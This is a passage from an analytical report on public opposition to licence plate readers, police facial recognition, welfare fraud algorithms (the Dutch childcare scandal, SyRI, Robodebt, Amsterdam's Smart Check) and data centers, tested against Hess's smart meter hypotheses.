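Plate readers reached American towns later, and resistance to them is more recent. Austin, Texas, and Evanston, Illinois, dropped Flock in 2025, before San Diego did. On November 3, 2026, League City, a Houston suburb with 55 cameras, held an advisory vote on whether to keep them. *Houston-area voters will get to decide fate of Flock cameras* (Runnels, 2026) describes it as the first such vote in Texas. Residents voted against the cameras by 25,436 to 21,673 in unofficial results. The council had already promised to remove or cover the cameras within 72 hours of certifying a "no", and the city was preparing to take them down the next day, according to *League City to remove Flock license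 plate cameras* (Spurs, 2026). Voters in York, Maine, also turned against Flock cameras.

League City voters rejected the cameras by 54% to 46%, though Lipton, who writes for the digital rights group EFF, says voters rejected them "overwhelmingly". The side against data centers won at least 60% in every vote that Miklian counted on the same day. The camera vote was probably closer partly because the cameras help solve crimes in the town that pays for them, whereas much of a data center's benefit goes elsewhere. Many of the 21,673 people who voted to keep the cameras may have shared the privacy worries but thought the cameras were worth it.

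New Jersey legislators want more information before they restrict anything. One bill would have the attorney general report on which facial recognition tools police can use and how accurate they are, then recommend a statewide policy (Janoski, 2026, *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*).

### Public support and arrests

The Home Office's *Options assessment* found that two in three people in Britain support police use of facial recognition, based on a survey the department commissioned. The Metropolitan Police puts support among Londoners at about 80%, but for using it "to help keep them safe", a phrase that mentions the benefit and none of the drawbacks.

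The Metropolitan Police has made more than 2,100 arrests using live facial recognition since the start of 2024, 24% of them for violence against women and girls, and more than 1,400 people have been charged or cautioned. Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that those cameras scanned 470,000 people and produced one false alert.

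The Home Office also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the year before. This is weaker evidence, because crime changes for many reasons and the Home Office gives no comparison with similar places that had no cameras. The arrest figures also don't show how many of the people arrested the police would have found anyway.

Police use of live facial recognition has also spread beyond finding people they want to arrest. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, officers used it to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The other 79 were attending legally, though many people would still support the stops. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) describes the Home Office's defence of plans to use the technology for administrative immigration enforcement. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, a group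 for European citizens in Britain, warns that mistakes in immigration records could lead officers to flag people who are in the country legally. This could happen even when the software matches a face correctly.

### Britain deploys first and legislates later

The Metropolitan Police first tried live facial recognition in 2016 and has used it operationally since 2020. In October 2019 the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, urged police forces to slow down and asked the government for a binding code of practice, according to Inside Privacy's *UK's Information Commissioner issues opinion on use of live facial recognition technology*. In August 2020 the human rights group Liberty won the first legal challenge to police use of the technology. The judges found that South Wales Police had given its officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use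 the cameras.

Police use of live facial recognition still grew without a specific law. By June 2026, 14 forces in England and Wales had used it, counting joint operations listed in Statewatch's *Police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. Earlier in 2026, a court upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy, and the force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, warned the government against over-regulating.

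On November 4, 2026, after a public consultation, the Home Office announced new rules:

- An independent watchdog will oversee police use and can seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules.
- A law will limit use to cases where officers believe that wanted people could be in the area.
- Police technologies must pass independent tests for bias by age, gender and race.
- Police will have a statutory code of practice, and shops and other businesses will have their own.

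The second rule would deal with the problem at the London stations, where police scanned 330,000 people and found nobody. If police scan only where they expect wanted people, a larger share of the alerts should be correct. The rule's effect depends on what counts as a belief, since an officer could say that wanted people might be in any large crowd. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports that policing minister Sarah Jones said she wouldn't expect the police to use facial recognition over an unpaid parking fine.

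None of this is law yet. When the consultation opened, the Home Office expected legislation to take about two years to pass, according to Computer Weekly. Meanwhile, the government has paid £11 million to triple the number of vans with live facial recognition.

### Do later rules restore trust?

Sixteen days after the announcement, it emerged that 100 Metropolitan Police officers were testing handheld facial recognition on London's streets. Big Brother Watch (2026) said the government's promises to regulate "increasingly ring hollow" and called for a halt to new deployments until Parliament passes a law. The group also found that Black and Asian people accounted for almost a quarter of handheld scans in South Wales, where they make up 7% of the population. A more accurate algorithm would not change that figure, because officers choose whom to scan.

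Liberty wants a watchdog that is independent of the government and police, and wants the police to get authorization before each deployment, as the European Union's AI Act requires. In an emergency, they could start scanning first and apply within 24 hours. The watchdog in the Home Office's announcement could act against a force that breaks the rules, but this is a weaker protection because the scanning would already have happened.

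The government's adviser on surveillance cameras, William Webster, is more positive. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plan as an important step. He also asked who will decide whether a particular use is acceptable, how officials will measure whether it is necessary, and whether the watchdog will have enough money.

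*Councils call for more regulation amid facial recognition rollout* (Peters, 2026) reports that local councils also want more regulation, even as more of them install the cameras. *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (Liberty Investigates, 2026) reports that North Tyneside has facial recognition on 193 cameras and Preston on 130, and that neither council consulted the public first. North Tyneside runs police watchlists on all of its cameras. Preston says it has only one watchlist, of people banned from the town hall, on a camera in the center where residents go for help with welfare benefits. A committee of the Local Government Association, which represents councils, has proposed advising councillors to consult residents before trying such systems.

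The new rules may do more to keep the support of people who already approve of facial recognition than to win over people who don't. Two in three people backed police use before there was any law, so most of the British public had little trust to regain. The campaigners object partly because police and councils started scanning people before there were rules, and a good law passed in 2028 can't change that. In August 2026 eight groups asked Nottinghamshire Police not to start using live facial recognition, according to *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police* (Collings, 2026). That force can still consult residents while refusing the cameras is a real option, whereas residents in North Tyneside would have to persuade the council to switch off a system it has already paid for.

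## What happens when public agencies adopt AI that people cannot contest?

Governments used two systems in the Netherlands and one in Australia to look for benefit fraud or overpayments, and all three ended in scandal or defeat in court. The Dutch childcare benefits system used machine learning, and Australia's Robodebt used fixed arithmetic. The Dutch government said its SyRI fraud system also followed simple rules, but kept those rules secret.

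### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities pay parents a benefit toward the cost of childcare. To decide which applications to examine, they used a model that scored each one's risk of being incorrect. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as self-learning, meaning that it changed its own scoring as it processed more cases. The model used citizenship as an input and gave higher risk scores to applicants who were not Dutch citizens, according to DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021).

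A self-learning model can reinforce a bias of this kind. Suppose equal numbers of Dutch and non-Dutch parents apply, and 5% of applications in each group contain a mistake. If officials check 400 non-Dutch applications and 100 Dutch ones, they will find about 20 mistakes in the first group and five in the second. A model that treats unchecked applications as correct will then estimate that non-Dutch parents make four times as many mistakes.

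A high score led to a check by an official, but the worst harm came afterwards, because for years the authorities took an all-or-nothing approach to repayment. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €300 of its own share of the costs might have to repay all of it. Nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, were wrongly accused of fraud over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Some of the parents fell into poverty.

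Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, fought the decisions for years before journalists and two members of parliament turned them into a national scandal. The government resigned in January 2021, but the same prime minister led the next government. The state promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, which comes to about a billion euros for 35,000 people.

Amnesty's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls the algorithm a small but important and neglected part of the scandal. A fairer algorithm would have sent different families to the officials, who would still have demanded full repayment.

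### SyRI: a model the judges could not examine

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or risk indication system) let Dutch agencies combine their records to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. It could use 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing. The state outlined the method in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court case that ended the system. People got points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer signs, and anyone whose total reached a cut-off was a potential hit. Analysts removed the hits they thought were false. The minister then sent the agencies a "risk report" on each remaining person, and could keep it for two years.

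One of the government's examples of a warning sign was a person with several garages who registers several vehicles in a short time. That person might simply restore old cars, but he could explain this only if he knew the government had used information about his garages, and the law did not require the government to tell him. The government announced each project in the official gazette, and people could ask whether they were in the register of reports, but few would have known to ask.

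Civil liberties groups sued, with the support of a trade union. The court applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, as Cuijpers and Koops had done with the Dutch meter bills. It accepted that welfare fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion, since the state put it at between half a billion and a billion euros. But the law also had to strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life, and the judges could not tell whether it did.

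The government had refused to disclose the risk model because people might change their behavior to avoid detection. The judges therefore could not confirm that SyRI was the "simple decision tree" the state described, or that its warning signs indicated fraud. They accepted ministers' assurance that SyRI did not use deep learning (a form of machine learning) at the time, but noted that the law allowed it. Nor could they check whether the model singled people out for being poor or having an immigrant background. This was a real danger, because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

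The government's reason for secrecy was understandable, since few tax offices publish a list of what triggers an audit. The court left some room for secrecy, objecting to it because there were not enough other legal safeguards to make up for it. One missing safeguard was an independent review of each project before it began, so the court might have accepted a secret model that an outside body had inspected. The judges also declined to order the government to publish its models.

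The court ruled SyRI unlawful because nobody outside the government could find out whether it had wrongly accused or discriminated against anyone. The court did not find that it had. The state had to pay €3,250.51 of the claimants' legal costs and lost the legal basis for the system. It did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued.

### Robodebt: how averaging created false debts

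Australians who receive social security report their earnings every fortnight, and the size of each payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. From 2015 the government checked these reports against tax records, which show income for a whole year. Its software divided the annual figure by 26 and, if the average was higher than what the person had reported, treated the difference as undeclared income. The government demanded repayment unless the person could prove otherwise, sometimes for payments made as far back as 2010.

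The method works for someone who earns the same amount all year. Suppose a woman instead earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then stops work to study and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight from January to June. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150. She correctly reports no earnings while studying.

| Each fortnight, January to June | Reality | Robodebt |
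|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $425 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $75 |
| "Overpayment" | $0 | $425 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to $5,525. Deanna Amato's case was similar. She worked full time for half of the tax year and studied for the other half, and the government claimed she owed $2,754. The letters went to an old address, so she learned of the debt only when the government took her $1,709 tax refund, InnovationAus reported.

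Cases like hers were common. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analyzed the government's data for the official inquiry, wrote on Austaxpolicy that fewer than 3% of young people on benefits who had earnings had a stable income throughout the year. The figure for unemployed people was about 5%.

Critics were attacking the averaging by the end of 2016. People could appeal to a tribunal, and some began to win in 2017, but the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. Each successful appeal canceled one debt but left the method in use. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, but in April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled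 the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues preparing the original proposal for Cabinet. The commission found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct but did not refer them to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

Amato sued with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. The agency wiped her debt in September 2019, shortly before the hearing. Her lawyers continued anyway, and in November the government conceded that averaging was unlawful.

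By then it had claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government promised to refund the money, and the court approved a further $112 million settlement. Lawyers reopened that settlement after a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, revealed how much officials had hidden. In June 2026 the court approved another $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants. The total cost to the government is more than $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The judge thanked two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Services Australia says some payments will not start until mid-2028.

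The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to have them reviewed and let independent experts examine the algorithms. Publishing the algorithm would have worked well against Robodebt, because anyone who had worked for only half the year could have seen the mistake. Publishing a machine learning model's inputs would be less useful, because the list doesn't show whom the model will wrongly flag.

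### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew about these failures when it began designing a welfare fraud model called Smart Check in 2019. At the time, caseworkers screened each application for benefits and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records and make unannounced home visits. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped software would choose cases better, so that it could investigate fewer people and find more errors.

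Smart Check used a type of machine learning that lets staff see how each input affects the score. Its 15 inputs included assets and earlier benefit claims but not gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. One employee had to check each flagged application, and another made the final decision.

The city also tested the model for bias, which required it to choose a definition of fairness. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, shows how the first version performed on four definitions.

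| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing wrong who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. A better model could not have removed this kind of conflict entirely unless it made no mistakes. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 applications in one group have serious errors, and 200 of every 1,000 in another. A model catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct applications in both groups. In the first group it flags 80 applications rightly and 90 wrongly, so 53% of the flags are wrong. In the second it flags 160 rightly and 80 wrongly, so 33% are wrong. Correct applications are equally likely to be flagged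 in both groups, but a flag is more likely to be wrong in the first.

Amsterdam chose the second measure in the table because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It nearly closed the gap in tests by changing how much weight the model gave to past cases involving people with Western and non-Western nationalities. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

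The pilot ran in the summer of 2023 on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications with errors. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse attributed the extra flags to the city probably having set the threshold too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse could not fully explain why the bias had reversed.

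In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the Smart Check pilot, although the project manager had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city now marks Smart Check as out of use in the national Algorithm Register, but the entry, titled *Researchworthiness*, still lists better judgment of applications than staff as one of its advantages.

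### Was careful design enough?

Amsterdam's precautions limited the damage. The city found the problem after 1,600 applications, whereas Robodebt reached 433,000 people. But careful design did not produce a model that worked or win over the people it would be used to assess.

The city had consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, since the fall of 2021. The committee's comments led the city to use fewer inputs and drop age. In March 2022 the Participation Council still asked the city to stop, arguing that the experiment affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead. City council members first heard about the project in the month the pilot was due to start, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing them instead of asking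 them.

The project manager, Paul de Koning, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have approved, because its members feared another scandal. He may be right, but the members had reasons to object that a bias test couldn't address. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, questioned whether a government should ever use people's past behavior to predict what they will do. He suggested an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied. It would also make mistakes, but a wrongly flagged person would get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

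The best counterargument is that Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whom its own tests had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that many of de Zwart's criticisms applied to the caseworkers too. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and added that the council had always said so. Canceling Smart Check therefore settled the dispute over it without making the screening fair. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

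Smart Check also shows the limits of human review and appeals. Applicants could challenge a rejection, but an appeal cannot undo a home visit, and the investigation itself harms people who have done nothing wrong.

### The disputes continue

Other agencies have kept similar systems. The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* lists examples in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia. By 2025 French campaigners were suing the national welfare authority over an algorithm that they say discriminates against people with low incomes or disabilities. The authority told Lighthouse that it had never audited the model for bias. Most people claim welfare because their income is low, so a model that treats low income as a warning sign will direct suspicion at the people welfare is meant for. This is true even if, as the authority could argue, people with low or irregular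 incomes make more mistakes because they claim benefits with complicated rules.

The debate also continues in the Netherlands, where a commission in May 2026 urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination (NL Times, 2026).

Surveys suggest that the people most affected by these systems trust them least. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in the United States and Britain that asked people to choose between a slower decision by a human official and a faster one by AI that wrongly rejected more claims. Benefit recipients were more reluctant to accept AI than non-recipients, who overestimated how willing recipients would be. Offering a right to appeal increased trust only slightly.

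The choice was hypothetical, and recipients might accept a system that made fewer mistakes than officials do. But the result is a reason to be cautious about general opinion polls on government AI, because most respondents will never have an algorithm check their claim. It also suggests that a right to appeal, which Australians had throughout Robodebt, is worth having but won't by itself make people trust a system.

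### Why opponents go to court

Residents rarely organize against welfare software the way they do against data centers. Under Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, but they were scattered across the country and each received a private letter. Many objectors told the Federal Court that they felt ashamed of being branded "welfare cheats", and people ashamed of a letter are unlikely to show it to their neighbors.

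A person who receives one letter also can't easily tell whether an error is isolated or part of a pattern. Amato could see that her own debt was wrong, but she could not see the other 433,000. People who handled many cases or could demand records, such as legal aid lawyers, tribunal members, auditors and journalists, could see the pattern, but even they often struggled. Lighthouse fought for more than a year to get this kind of material in some other investigations, although Amsterdam handed it over immediately. The Ombudsman had the legal power to investigate Robodebt but reached the wrong conclusion because officials misled the investigation.

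Challenging these systems in court takes time. Robodebt ran for more than four years, and the law behind SyRI was in force for six. By the time a court rules, people have already paid, and winning mostly gets them refunds. Opponents of a data center can sometimes win before construction starts.

The exceptions were cases in which people learned about the software early and could object as a group. One involved Amsterdam's Participation Council, and another was in Rotterdam, where the authorities used SyRI on two whole districts and informed residents by letter. Residents and the trade union FNV campaigned against it, and the city stopped using SyRI in 2019, months before the court ruled. Privacy First credits the lawsuit, but the campaign and the lawsuit probably helped each other.

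## Which causes of the smart meter backlash carry over to AI?

Some causes of the smart meter backlash reappear in every AI dispute, while others hardly appear outside the meter cases. The table rates seven of them. "Strong" means a cause was one of the main reasons for opposition in most of the disputes described so far. "Weak" means it mattered in some disputes or to some opponents, and "absent" means at most a few individuals raised it. The ratings are judgments, and another reader of the same evidence might move several by a step.

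| Cause | Smart meters | Data centers | Facial recognition | License plate readers | AI in public services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Strong | Absent | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Health | Strong | Weak | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Bills and charges | Strong | Strong | Absent | Weak | Strong |
| Imposition without consent | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Distrust of the operator | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong |
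| Secrecy | Weak | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| No personal exit | Strong until opt-outs | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |

Privacy concerns carry over best to license plate readers, which, like smart meters, record people's daily routines in searchable form. Gioino (2026) reports in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* that Cave Creek, a town near Phoenix, ended its contract with Flock in August 2026. Officials had concluded that they couldn't guarantee residents' privacy once outside police could search the town's data. Facial recognition raises a similar objection, since it scans everyone to find a few people. Privacy hardly matters in data center disputes, and none of the four groups of arguments that Koyama and colleagues found on Reddit concerns it. In public services, privacy decided the SyRI case, but Australians who received Robodebt letters mainly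 objected to debts they didn't owe.

Health was the leading complaint about smart meters in North America, but it carries over least to AI. Nobody seems to fear that a police camera will make them ill, even though many of these cameras also transmit by radio. Neighbors of data centers do worry about exhaust and noise. *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing* (Rauh, Reece and Simko, 2026) covers 1,707 local government meetings that discussed data centers. Air quality was the least common of 15 topics, but the people who raised it were the most negative. Their worry has a firmer basis than fear of a meter's radio because diesel exhaust is an established hazard, though how much of it reaches the neighbors is uncertain.

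Worry about electricity bills carries over to data centers almost unchanged, because the same utility commissions approve the spending and the same ratepayers can't switch companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey cited by the think tank Brookings, 77% of respondents worried that data centers would raise their rates. In the Bakersfield billing dispute, PG&E's customers said the company assumed they were wrong until they proved otherwise. Similarly, in Robodebt, the Australian government formally put the burden of proof on the people it billed. The difference is that nearly all of PG&E's meters were accurate. Cost matters much less for cameras. Tempe, Arizona, paid Flock $80,000, and TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) lists cost as only one of several reasons for cancellations.

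Utilities often told households about the meter in a letter that gave the installation date, and some police forces told the public even less. Detroit signed its facial recognition contract without public input or the council's approval, according to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026). EFF reports that Sarah Parady, a city council member, described a surveillance program as having "no public process". Imposition is a weak cause of backlash in public services because most people on benefits learned about the software only when it led to an accusation against them, and by then they were fighting the accusation.

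Distrust is easiest to see with license plate readers. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) reports that Mountain View, California, canceled its Flock contract in February 2026 after unauthorized access to the system. Tempe canceled because the mayor thought the risk was too great, although the city's monthly audits had found no misuse. The distrust rating for data centers is the least certain in the table, because few of the opposing Reddit posts were mainly about corporate accountability and surveys conflict on how much people's opinion of the AI industry matters.

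Secrecy matters more in the AI disputes than it did with smart meters, which installers had to bring to people's homes. In 2025, so many people in Howell, Michigan, wanted to object to a data center that the city held the hearing in a high school gymnasium, and the company behind the proposal was still anonymous, according to Heatmap's *Data Centers Are the New NIMBY Battleground*. British police mostly use facial recognition in plain view, so secrecy counts as a weak cause of opposition there, although reporters uncovered secret use in New Orleans.

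The table starts from the causes of the smart meter backlash, so it omits the main objection to facial recognition and welfare software. Critics object that these systems lead to false accusations, and more often against some groups than others. Tawana Petty told Detroit's council in 2020 that the police were using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A faulty meter can overcharge a household, but it doesn't get anyone wrongly stopped by the police. The table also omits data centers' use of water and land, which has no counterpart in the meter backlash.

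### Hess's four hypotheses

Hess ended his 2014 study with four expectations about opposition to smart meters. He wrote them before the AI disputes began, so they can serve as predictions.

He expected more opposition where nobody could opt out. The AI disputes fit that loosely, since nobody can opt out of a data center next door or a camera on a public road. But a proper test would need some places where people can opt out, and there are none. Being unable to opt out also can't explain the timing of the disputes. Residents could never opt out of data centers, yet Rauh and colleagues found that the share of local government meetings that discussed them rose from under 1% in early 2023 to nearly 10% in the spring of 2026. In Britain, most people support police facial recognition although passers-by can't refuse it. Being unable to opt out seems to affect what people do once they object more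 than whether they object.

The evidence for this hypothesis was weak even for smart meters. Hess chose his seven states because they had adopted opt-outs. Opponents had often forced states to adopt them, so his list was bound to include places with fierce campaigns.

Hess also expected the leading grievance to depend on the technology and on the type of group. The technology clearly matters, as the table shows, and groups differ too. Save Our Sunsets, a property rights group in Oklahoma, opposes data centers along with wind farms, solar farms and power lines, and calls them all green energy projects, according to the blog post *Data Centers are Radicalizing People Against Clean Energy*. The NAACP concentrates on air pollution. But the type of group probably matters less than it did with meters, when right-wing websites wrote about government spying and other sites wrote only about illness.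 When the National Security Institute asked people to explain their views in their own words, "water" and "power" were the most common words among opponents in both parties. Hess's expectation is hard to disprove, because almost any spread of grievances would fit it.

#### The party out of power

Hess's third expectation was that whichever party was out of power would take up the cause, and candidates in 2026 mostly behaved that way. President Trump, a Republican, said that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" a large data center, PBS reports. Democrats campaigned against them. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers", according to Trapnell. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes how Gina Hinojosa demanded a moratorium from the Republican governor of Texas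 and then won his office. The Wisconsin polls also fit Hess's expectation, since Democrats there turned sharply against data centers in the winter while Republicans' views hardly changed.

Voters on ballot measures did not divide this way. Miklian could match 38 of the places that voted on data centers in November with their 2024 presidential results. Of these, 29 had leaned Republican and nine Democratic, and all 38 voted against data centers. If people followed their party, some of the 29 should have supported an industry the president champions. These results don't show that Republicans are more opposed than Democrats, and Annenberg's survey found them less opposed. Measures reached the ballot where opponents had organized, and developers often want land in rural areas, where Republicans tend to win.

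Opposition within the president's party is also strongest among conservatives, whose party loyalty might seem most likely to suppress it. In survey data reported by Spotlight PA (2026), 53% of conservative Republicans opposed a local data center, compared with 44% of moderate Republicans.

Politicians in office have also changed sides on data centers faster than Hess's smart meter cases suggest. British Columbia's government defended its meters for years. Governor Abbott of Texas went from welcoming data centers to pausing them in three months, according to Axios' *Data center backlash echoes fossil fuel politics*, and Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, also reversed himself.

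Resistance to license plate readers was closer to Hess's pattern at first. Michigan Public (2026) reported in February, when questions about sharing data with outside agencies were prominent, that the liberal college towns of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Eugene, Oregon, were among the places that had dropped Flock early. By August the resistance had spread well beyond such towns. Republican-leaning Cave Creek canceled three hours after Democratic-leaning Tempe. On the same day Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into Flock, and Bernie Sanders promised a bill against it. Hess's hypothesis seems to describe who takes up an issue early better than who ends up supporting it. Texas will soon provide another test. If Hess is right, Democrats there should become less keen on restricting data centers once they are running the state, and Republicans keener.

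#### What happens after a concession

Finally, Hess expected concessions to weaken opposition somewhat and shift it to related issues. Flock's experience fits that prediction. By late August it had cut its default retention period for records from 30 days to seven and begun requiring officers to enter a case code before searching. But a driver who passes eight cameras each working day would still have about 40 records on file at any time, and police elsewhere could still search them, which Cave Creek had objected to. League City still voted to remove its cameras in November.

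In Detroit, the campaign against facial recognition led to a surveillance oversight ordinance like San Diego's, which gave opponents a say over future systems, but the city still renewed its facial recognition contract.

A concession on a data center can directly cause the next complaint, as when saving water adds to the load on the grid. If a town refuses the data center outright, that usually ends the argument there but may start one in the next town the developer tries.

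Different opponents may hold different grievances, as was probably the case in California, rather than the same people moving from one grievance to another. If so, a company that settles one complaint will still face the others, which were there all along. Nobody seems to have tested this by following the same opponents of data centers or cameras over time.

### Refusing alone and refusing together

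The largest difference between smart meters and data centers is who can refuse them. Households could often refuse a meter, though they could rarely stop the program. Towns can refuse a data center, but if one is built next door, a resident can't opt out.

An opt-out protects even a small minority of objectors, but a town vote protects them only if they are the majority. Suppose that 40 of a town's 1,000 households object, about the share that refused meters in Vermont. With an opt-out, those 40 keep their old meters. If the town votes on a data center instead, the 40 lose and have to live near it. If 600 households object, they can refuse meters while the other 400 still get them, but a vote blocks the data center for everyone, including the 400 who hoped for the jobs or the tax revenue.

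#### Bargaining

A single household has little bargaining power, and BC Hydro installed nearly all its meters before asking anyone's permission. But a company that needs a whole town's agreement has to win people over. The National Security Institute asked 2,642 people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% said they would need more than $1 million. Among households with incomes above $150,000, the median was $50,000.

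The institute estimates that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. If the survey answers are accurate, this would win over half of the non-supporters and raise support from about 17% to 59%. People may have named more than their lowest price, because a survey gives them no reason not to. But the answers suggest that the usual community payment, which might come to a few hundred dollars per household, is far too small to change most minds.

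A company's threat to build elsewhere also loses some of its force. As Miklian points out, the threat works on officials who want the investment, but residents who oppose a data center get what they want when the company leaves. These residents can also threaten to vote the officials out. Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026) describes a man who warned county commissioners, "We will primary you," after they approved a data center near his home. He then beat a four-term incumbent in the Democratic primary.

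The town's advantage doesn't last. Miklian cites an older theory of foreign investment, which holds that a host government gains power once a company has spent money on a site and can't easily move. In the United States, vested rights partly reverse this, so a town has the most power before the developer has spent much, often before residents know about the project.

#### Who takes part

Opt-outs let the people who cared most about meters solve part of their problem and stop campaigning, as Hess predicted some would. Neighbors of a proposed data center can't opt out, so they have to persuade other people. Zweifel-Keegan describes the usual pattern in *A view from DC*. Residents discover the project late, start a Facebook group, fill the zoning hearings and demand a moratorium. If officials refuse, they search land records and utility filings and turn to lawsuits, recalls or ballot measures,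 then share what they have learned with people in other towns.

The people who speak at hearings don't represent the whole town. Miklian cites research on housing disputes which found that homeowners with time to attend have disproportionate influence. Rauh and colleagues found that discussion of data centers was nearly 25 percentage points more positive than negative when only officials spoke, but about 60 points more negative than positive when members of the public did more than three quarters of the talking.

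People also have to hear about a meeting before they can attend. Miklian looked for news coverage of the first project recorded in each of 191 counties. By the month the project appeared in the records, journalists had reported on it in 60% of the counties with at least three local news outlets and 40% of those with fewer. In 15 counties, the coverage gave the date of an upcoming meeting, typically 12 days ahead, and residents attended or spoke in 11 of them. A town with no newspaper may be less likely than its neighbor to refuse a project in time, even if both have the same legal power to do so.

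Few customers refused a smart meter, so utilities could reasonably describe the opponents as a vocal minority. But the November ballots show that the angry residents at data center hearings were closer to the majority view than the officials were, at least in the towns that voted.

#### Outcomes

Most smart meter programs went ahead, partly because higher authorities in California and France made sure that local bans had no effect. A utility had to cover its whole territory, so a local ban threatened the program. A data center needs only one site, so a state can often let one county reject it as long as another accepts it. Opponents of data centers have therefore won far more local fights than opponents of meters did. But by October 2026, 445 of the 3,222 US counties (14%) had a local restriction somewhere within them, and many of those restrictions covered a single city, so developers still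 had plenty of other places to try. The industry as a whole may still go ahead much as the meter programs did. The main threat to that is a halt by states or utilities, which a developer can't avoid by moving to the next county.

License plate readers fall somewhere in between. A town can cancel its cameras, but its residents still pass other towns' cameras when they drive to work. Cancellation can also be slow. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (Hughes, 2026) reports that some police departments unplugged or removed the cameras themselves after Flock ignored requests to take them down. Each cancellation also makes the network less useful to everyone else who searches it, which gives a town some influence beyond its borders. Secure Justice, a group that opposes surveillance, counts 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. Flock says that it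 has signed about ten new cities this year for each one it lost, and that more than 5,000 communities use its products.

People on benefits can't leave the system without giving up the income, and they rarely make up the majority needed to reject it by vote.

### Rival comparisons

Other writers compare data centers with fracking, pipelines, railroads and wind farms. All four are more like data centers than smart meters are in that they take up land and place most of their burdens on the people nearby.

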